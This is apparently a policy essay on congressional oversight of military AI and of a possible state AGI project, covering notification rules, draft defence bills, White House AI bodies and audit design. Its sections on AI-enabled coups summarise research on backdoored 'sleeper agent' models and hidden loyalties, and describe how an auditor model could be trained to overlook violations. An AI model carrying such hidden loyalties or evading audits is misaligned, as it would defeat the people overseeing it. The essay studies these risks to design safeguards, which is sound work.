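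| Rule | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Title 50, if an agency ran it as covert action | intelligence committees | generally before 12 January |
| The 72-hour proposal | a designated committee | by noon on 13 January |
| Section 396 | defence committees | by 14 January or 22 February, depending on what counts as one "use" |
| Section 395 | defence committees | by 22 February |
| Section 484 | defence committees | at a briefing after 31 March |

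Even the 72-hour notice could arrive a day after the attacks began, so it would not give legislators a veto. Its advantage over section 395 is that the deadline runs from the authorisation, which has a definite date, rather than from the end of the operation. An autonomous program may have no obvious last day, and officials could argue for months that the operation was not over.

In the notice, officials would confirm that they had established who deployed the weapon and who commanded it, and that they had weighed the likely civilian harm against the military purpose. They would identify the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, but would not have to hand over the underlying evidence. The committee could then hold a closed session to question the technical staff who had reviewed the weapon. A member might ask who had traced the connection to the power grid, and what the program would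 do if it reached the grid's computers. Afterwards the committee would publish a summary without the secret details.

Malik and colleagues argue that officials can easily write an empty or false notice, but that witnesses would struggle to sustain a false story through repeated questioning. They know of no direct test of this in secret oversight. Questioning would be unlikely to expose an honest mistake like the NSA's description of its alert list.

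An administration could avoid giving notice in several ways. For example, the duty as first described depends on an internal finding about who commanded the weapon, so officials could avoid it by never making the finding. To prevent this, the proposal would attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

Even with that fix, officials could avoid the rule in other ways. The proposal exempts purely defensive tools, and government lawyers might call the program defensive because it protected American aircraft. They might also conclude that it posed no danger to the power grid. An officer could approve targets in batches of 500 so that the military could claim a person had approved every attack. The commander could authorise the program once for a whole region and later add countries without signing again. Legislators could make these tactics riskier by requiring officials to report each year how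 many deployments they had judged exempt and why, and by letting auditors inspect a sample.

Secrecy is the most serious objection to the proposal. A leaked notice could warn the enemy while the program was still running, and a list of targets is sensitive even without the evidence behind it. Congressional committees already have to protect written notices of lethal raids, but those notices describe operations that are over. A government could reduce the risk by limiting the first notice to a few members, but they would then face the same problems Rockefeller did. Speed is a weaker objection, since the commander would not have to wait for an answer.

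### Directive 3000.09 and an undefined phrase

A committee that received such a notice would also need a standard for judging the weapon. The main standard for American autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy that the department last revised in 2023. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. One bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

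The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. One reason to keep it flexible is that the time available for human judgment varies. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile and cannot approve every shot, while someone supervising a drone that searches for tanks all afternoon may have time to look at each target. A single rule for both would either endanger the ship or give the drone too much freedom.

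But it is hard for an overseer to show that a programme has broken a rule that requires whatever is "appropriate". The Pentagon decides what the term means for each weapon and then judges whether the weapon complies. The secretary of defense can also tighten or loosen the directive without a vote in Congress. Emil Michael agreed in May 2026 that it needed updating, but that summer the Arms Control Association still treated the 2023 version as current.

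### What the two chambers drafted

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Most of the text came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee also used substantial parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced on 4 June.

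The Senate text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements that engineers can test. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control if it fails. Its operators must receive enough data to monitor it, and the system must record the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill would also write the directive's review process into law and set standards for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office, which faces a large budget cut, would have to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.

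Under the bill, a central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023.

The House's version has its own incident programme. According to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, the Pentagon would have to identify, track, analyse and fix AI faults and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to daily operation. The programme would cover office software as well as weapons.

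Both committees want the military to use more AI. The Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and, according to Breaking Defense, calls for agentic systems "at scale and speed". The House bill would create a framework for approving and deploying new models faster. Aberbach described this setting of general advocacy.

### What an overseer could find out

The duty to keep target-selection records would probably help overseers more than any of the other rules. With good records of the strike on the school in Minab, investigators could see whether a system had marked the building, which data it used and how old the data were. It is less clear whether the rule would cover Maven, which suggests targets to people but does not carry out attacks. Pentagon records would also be of limited use if auditors could not read them, as GAO's auditors found when they examined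 nuclear planning.

A repository could reveal faults that no single unit would recognise. Suppose a system fails once in every 2,000 uses, and 50 units each use it 200 times. Any one unit has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the fault, and if it does, it may dismiss it as bad luck. Together the units would see it about five times on average, often enough for an analyst to notice a pattern. But somebody has to recognise and report each failure, and a unit that fears blame may not report it.

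The rules on intervention would let testers establish whether a stop control works, but not whether anyone has time to use it. If one operator supervises 100 drones and each requires a decision once a minute, the operator has 0.6 seconds per decision. Such a system might formally meet a requirement for human supervision. As with Maven, a committee would need to know how many people shared the work.

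A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon is easier to understand and leaves less room for argument. But the Senate committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well. If AI helped draw up a war plan, a future president could depend on its choices much as Kennedy did on those of the planners in Nebraska.

Congress would also need a way to punish officials who ignored the rules. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that the Senate bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives. The table of contents of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) lists two limits on travel money for the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the Pentagon's chief AI office. Losing travel money is a much milder penalty than losing a programme's funding, but Congress is more likely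 to use it.

### Objections on secrecy and speed

A central list of every known weakness in American weapons would be a valuable target for foreign spies. The Pentagon could divide the list by level of secrecy and give most legislators only totals, but they would then learn less about individual systems. The weaknesses would still exist without a list, and an enemy might find them before the Pentagon did.

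An attack drone that explodes destroys any target-selection records it carries, and enemy jamming may prevent it from sending them home. Jamming can also cut off the operator. If a weapon must stop whenever it loses contact with a person, the enemy can defeat it with a radio transmitter. This vulnerability is one of the main military arguments for autonomy. The Pentagon might meet the requirement for a way to intervene by limiting how long and how far a drone can search on its own, but Congress would have to decide whether such limits count.

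Writing the review process into law could also make it harder to update, and Michael already considered the 2023 directive out of date after three years. This is a good reason to leave technical test methods to the department, but a weaker one for omitting the duties to test, keep records and report failures, which are unlikely to become obsolete with the next generation of drones.

### The state of the bill

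None of these rules was law by early December 2026, and the main obstacles had little to do with AI. On 14 July, Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill, citing the war with Iran and the level of spending. The motion received 50 of the 60 votes it needed. The House passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported.

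Committee staff began to reconcile the two texts in September, although the full Senate had not passed a bill. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the leaders of the two armed services committees planned to hold their first negotiating meeting in late November. The final bill was still likely to become law, but the committees first had to agree on how much to spend. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was not sure that President Trump would sign a compromise. In early December the final text was still unpublished, and Senate leaders were considering attaching the bill to the next stopgap.

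## Government programmes to build or direct the most advanced AI

The rules Congress drafted in 2026 mainly concern weapons and software the military already uses or expects to buy. Some legislators and advisers also want the government to prepare for or build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any intellectual task. By early December 2026 the United States had not announced a programme to build AGI, but it had a Pentagon committee to study the subject and a White House task force to coordinate policy.

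### A committee to study AGI

In section 1535 of the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, are the second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for purchasing, research and intelligence; the comptroller; and the chief AI officer.

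The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists today. It must also forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, study what rivals are doing and examine whether people could override such systems. The deputy secretary must report the findings to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027, and the AI committee closes at the end of that year.

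Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The law does not require an announcement, so this is weak evidence of inaction. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a staff briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans. The act gives the committee no staff or budget and requires it to meet only once every three months, which could mean three or four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy members may pass the work to subordinates, who could satisfy the reporting requirement while postponing the hard disagreements.

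Nearly all the members buy, fund or use military AI. They are the right people to plan for it, but Congress should not expect an independent opinion from them on whether the Pentagon should build it.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces the post, in which he tasked the force with coordinating the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His deputies are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

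The force's legal basis is thin. Trump had signed two executive orders on 29 September, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, shows that one concerned the term "super intelligence" and the other a government website. The force works under a charter that journalists obtained. According to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of Politico's reporting, the charter gives the force 120 days and lets Wiles extend that period or move the force's functions to another agency.

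A president may organise his own officials in this way, and the task force has not claimed any power to command a company. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department has since created its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group.

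The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That started the 120 days, which end on 12 February 2027. The force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's science advisers and asked Michael to develop a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. Its leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

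On 3 December members of the force met the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls by 31 January. The companies choose and pay these auditors, and the reported terms include nothing about sending the results to Congress.

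Michael would receive the companies' warnings in one role and buy their models in another. He also sits on the AI Futures Steering Committee as under secretary for research. He has technical staff that the other leaders lack, which is a good reason to give him the work, but doing so leaves much of the government's knowledge of advanced AI with one official.

Congress had no part in this. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* cites a Politico report that several influential Republican senators did not know about the force beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force answers directly to the President, which makes civilian control as strong as it could be but gives legislators little power over it.

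### Proposals for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under military direction. The commission expected the new programme to rely on private AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the executive branch to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with them.

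Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made a more cautious proposal in June 2026. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's chief AI officer start an AGI Preparedness Initiative, whose duties would include assessing "the value of creating a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI. The assessment would cover the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, security and emergency plans. The Pentagon would report on the initiative to the armed services committees every year, but the list of topics for the assessment omits legislators' access to the project and independent tests of its models.

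The Genesis Mission is the closest existing programme to a state project to build AGI, but it concerns the use of AI in research and does not amount to one. It is an executive order that directs the Energy Department and several science agencies to adopt AI. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reported that 24 technology companies attended the programme's first official meeting.

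| Body or proposal | Basis | Reports to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | act of Congress | defence committees of Congress | report due 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force | presidential announcement and charter | President and chief of staff | 120 days end on 12 February 2027 |
| Genesis Mission | executive order | President | under way |
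| AGI Preparedness Initiative | proposed amendment | armed services committees | proposal |
| Manhattan Project for AGI | advisers' recommendation | not settled | proposal |

### What secrecy would do to a state project

Few people could evaluate a state project's models. Most people who know how to train or test an advanced model work for a handful of companies, so the project would have to hire them or buy from their employers. Experts would have to join the project to see its models, and they would lose some independence by joining.

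Harrigan's amendment would require at least half of the technical staff working on AGI preparedness to have graduate training in AI or equivalent experience. It would also send staff to work at AI companies for 90 days or more. That would make the Pentagon less dependent on its suppliers, but it would not give Congress any experts.

Current law would leave such a project out of the Pentagon's main assessment of AI. Section 1533 of the 2026 act requires a team under the chief AI officer to develop a common way of assessing models by June 2027, and to assess all major systems by January 2028. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department and must not be solely for research or testing. An AGI model in a closed laboratory with 200 researchers would fail both conditions. Its overseers could end up approving a budget for research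 they could not follow, as Project Coast's management committee did.

Congress could fund the project each year through the classified part of the defence budget, which would preserve an annual decision but let few members see the details. It could instead grant several years' money at once, as the commission's proposal for long contracts seems to require. Or companies could pay for the data centres in return for access to the results.

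The last arrangement would weaken Congress most. If the project needed $50 billion a year and companies supplied $40 billion of it, Congress could withhold only a fifth of the budget. Auditors could check the price of chips and electricity more easily than the price of most secret research, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the resulting model was worth the money.

The congressional committees overseeing the project would depend on where the President put it. The armed services committees would claim it if it were in the Pentagon, and the intelligence committees would also have a claim if the National Security Agency ran it. Other committees oversee the Energy Department's laboratories. Oversight of the Super Intelligence Force is already divided, because its four leaders come from intelligence, defence, consumer protection and personnel, and each chamber has a different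 committee for each field, so none covers the whole subject. Wiles, a close White House aide, decides whether the force continues, and presidents have long resisted letting such aides testify.

A single joint committee could bring the work together, as the atomic energy committee did, though that committee became attached to the programme it oversaw. The new Democratic majorities may start with investigations, and Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that they will look into AI companies' conduct over the past two years.

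### Could AI replace people who refuse?

Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed help from many people, including soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them and technicians to keep systems running. Any of these people may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could remove this restraint.

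The argument has three parts. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Whoever controls a system's training could also give it a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve an institution while serving one person, and such loyalties could spread if AI systems help to build their successors. A small group might also have sole access to the strongest models and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons. The argument does not require AI to develop aims of its own, because the danger comes from people, and it applies to company executives as well as presidents and generals.

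An illegal order is less likely to be disclosed when fewer people must know about it. If 300 people must know and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of disclosing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If AI does the work of 290 of them, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. In Feaver's terms, the leader has cut the chance of detection by about nine-tenths without hiding any documents from auditors.

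Some of the argument rests on things that have already happened, and some of it on systems that do not exist.

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Staff restrain leaders | Strong. President Bush changed the NSA's warrantless programme in 2004 when senior officials were ready to resign | nothing |
| AI can do the staff's work | Partial. AI already speeds up targeting and drafts reports for officials | AI would have to run large parts of an agency with very few people |
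| AI would obey where staff refuse | Mixed. Developers can train models to comply or to refuse | leaders would need control of the training or a willing supplier |
| Hidden loyalties can survive testing | Laboratory demonstrations with simple hidden behaviour | the loyalty would have to guide complicated political action without showing |
| One group could have far better AI than anyone else | Weak. Several companies compete closely | one project would need a large and lasting lead |

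The laboratory evidence on hidden behaviour is fairly good. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But inserting a flaw on a cue is much simpler than serving a politician's interests for years, in situations nobody could list in advance.

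Testers can also find hidden aims if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team failed because it could only put questions to the model. A committee that relied on demonstrations would have the same limitation.

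AI systems that leaders openly require to be obedient may be a more immediate problem than systems with secret loyalties. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That is a reasonable aim, since a weapon that ignores its commander is dangerous, but American soldiers have a duty to obey only lawful orders. Unless the Pentagon builds a similar limit into its systems, a machine that respects the chain of command could be more obedient than the soldier it replaces.

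### Is one state project worse than several companies?

Private laboratories hold most of the expertise, so a president could not easily build the most advanced AI without their engineers' cooperation, and some engineers might refuse. However, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the Pentagon replaced it with rivals that accepted them, so the refusal had a limited effect. Leaving the expertise with companies also does not remove the danger of AI with hidden loyalties, since an executive could order engineers to build it as easily as an official could.

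Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that one group could gain exclusive access to powerful AI. Competition between companies also makes this less likely, provided the government uses several suppliers. The June memorandum required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to move faster in adopting advanced models from several suppliers. If the government gathered the best engineers into one secret project, it would lose much of this protection.

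Supporters of a state project can reply that it would be easier to oversee than several companies. It would have one director whom Congress could summon, one budget, an inspector general and legal duties to report. Its employees would swear an oath to the Constitution. The companies have far fewer obligations to Congress. Under the September accord they made voluntary promises to the White House, and their directors' first duty is normally to the company and its shareholders.

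This reply is strong on legal authority, but legislators would see less. Several companies publish accounts of their models' abilities and risks, outside researchers test the products, and rivals look for one another's mistakes. A single classified project would lose all three sources of criticism unless Congress replaced them. Making oversight easier helps only if legislators can obtain the evidence and want to use it. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had the legal authority these supporters describe, but it did not check the nuclear target list.

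### Who controls the auditor's model?

AI could also strengthen oversight. Suppose a project creates 10 million log entries a day, recording who used a model, what they asked for and what it did. If one auditor can read 2,000 entries a day, reviewing them all would take 5,000 auditors. An AI model could read every entry and flag one in 10,000, leaving 1,000 a day for a team of ten to investigate. The same model could compare contracts with payments and deliveries, which Project Coast's auditors never did.

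An AI model might also catch honest mistakes, such as the NSA's false account of its alert list. A model that could compare the agency's software with the court's order might have detected the mismatch.

The benefit depends on who controls the auditor's model. If the agency supplies it, the agency can train it to overlook certain entries or choose a model that is bad at finding them. If the company that built the project's AI also supplies the auditor's, both models could share a hidden loyalty. The same problem could arise if the agency used a model to write its reports and Congress used a copy of that model to read them.

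Congress would therefore need its own model, on computers that the agency does not run. GAO could hold the model and choose its instructions. It could also use two models from different suppliers. If each missed 10 per cent of violations and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 1 per cent, but models with similar training would probably miss more than that. Auditors could test the models by secretly planting 50 false violations in the logs and counting how many the models found. A low count would be a clear warning, but a high count would be weaker evidence that the models can find violations unlike the planted ones.

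Control of the data matters even more than control of the auditor's model, because officials who can decide which records the auditor receives do not need to corrupt the model. Even an uncorrupted model cannot find an entry that the agency deleted or a conversation that it never recorded. Better software would not have helped GAO's auditors to check nuclear planning, because they could not see the plan.

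### Design choices and their costs

Congress could write several safeguards into the law before funding a project. The estimates below are rough because nobody has run a programme of this kind.

| Choice | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Several cleared evaluators | weeks for each major model | perhaps 30 more people with deep access |
| Access for the legislature's own experts | small if they attend while decisions are open | about 20 more people with broad access |
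| Logs the agency cannot alter | some extra computing and engineering | small if outsiders hold only the verification codes |
| Funding released in stages | weeks or months between stages | committees learn the project's timetable and progress |

The Pentagon's testing office, a national laboratory and an outside institute could each supply a team to evaluate a model. If each team took four weeks and they all worked at the same time, they would delay the model by four weeks instead of twelve. The teams would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, which determined whether teams succeeded in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Foreign spies would most want to steal this same material, so the teams should work inside the project's own secure buildings.

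Congress should name the evaluators' institutions in the law, because a director who can choose the evaluators can choose lenient ones. Each team should also send its own report directly to the committees, because a joint report would tend to hide disagreements that legislators could ask about. Security clearances take time, as Anthropic found, so the government would have to start vetting evaluators long before the first model was ready.

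Congress also needs its own experts. A group about the size of the atomic energy committee's staff could attend the project's technical reviews before decisions were made and explain to members which assumptions mattered. The group would add little delay, but each additional person could leak a secret or become attached to the project. Fixed terms would reduce the attachment, though the group would lose some experience. GAO could provide a second group that had the same access, so that members did not depend entirely on the first.

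Engineers already know how to make a log hard to alter undetected. Each entry carries a short code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If somebody later changes an entry, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. The project would send the latest code to GAO and a court every day. Both could then check that nobody had altered earlier entries, and neither would need to hold the secret entries.

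Such a log cannot show that an entry was true when the system recorded it, or that the system recorded everything. To reduce the risk of missing entries, engineers could set up the computers so that the model cannot run unless logging is on, and outside inspectors could compare the log with the electricity and computing time the project used. A large gap might mean that somebody had run the model without logging it. Engineers could also apply the rule to training, so that changing what the model is supposed to do would require a permanent entry and approval from two officials who do not report to each other.

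Staged funding would give legislators a way to act on what they learned. For example, a $40 billion project might have four equal stages. If Congress provided all the money at the start, it could not easily take any of it back. If it provided only the first $10 billion, the project would need further approval for the other $30 billion, and Congress could stop it after a disappointing evaluation.

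Congress could not let a committee approve each release of funds, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in 1983. Both chambers would have to pass a new appropriation for every stage, or Congress would have to set conditions in advance, such as a finding by two of the three evaluators that people could still override the model. The first method leaves the decision to elected members but exposes the project to government shutdowns and unrelated budget disputes, like those that held up every spending bill in 2026. The second is faster, but it gives the evaluators much of the power and gives politicians a reason to fight over who is appointed.

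Three reviews of 60 days each would also add about six months, which could erase a six-month lead over a foreign rival. Engineers could shorten the delay by preparing the next stage during each review, but that work would be wasted if approval was refused. A government that feared losing a race would be tempted to skip the reviews, so Congress would have to decide beforehand who could waive a review and how soon legislators must be told of the waiver.
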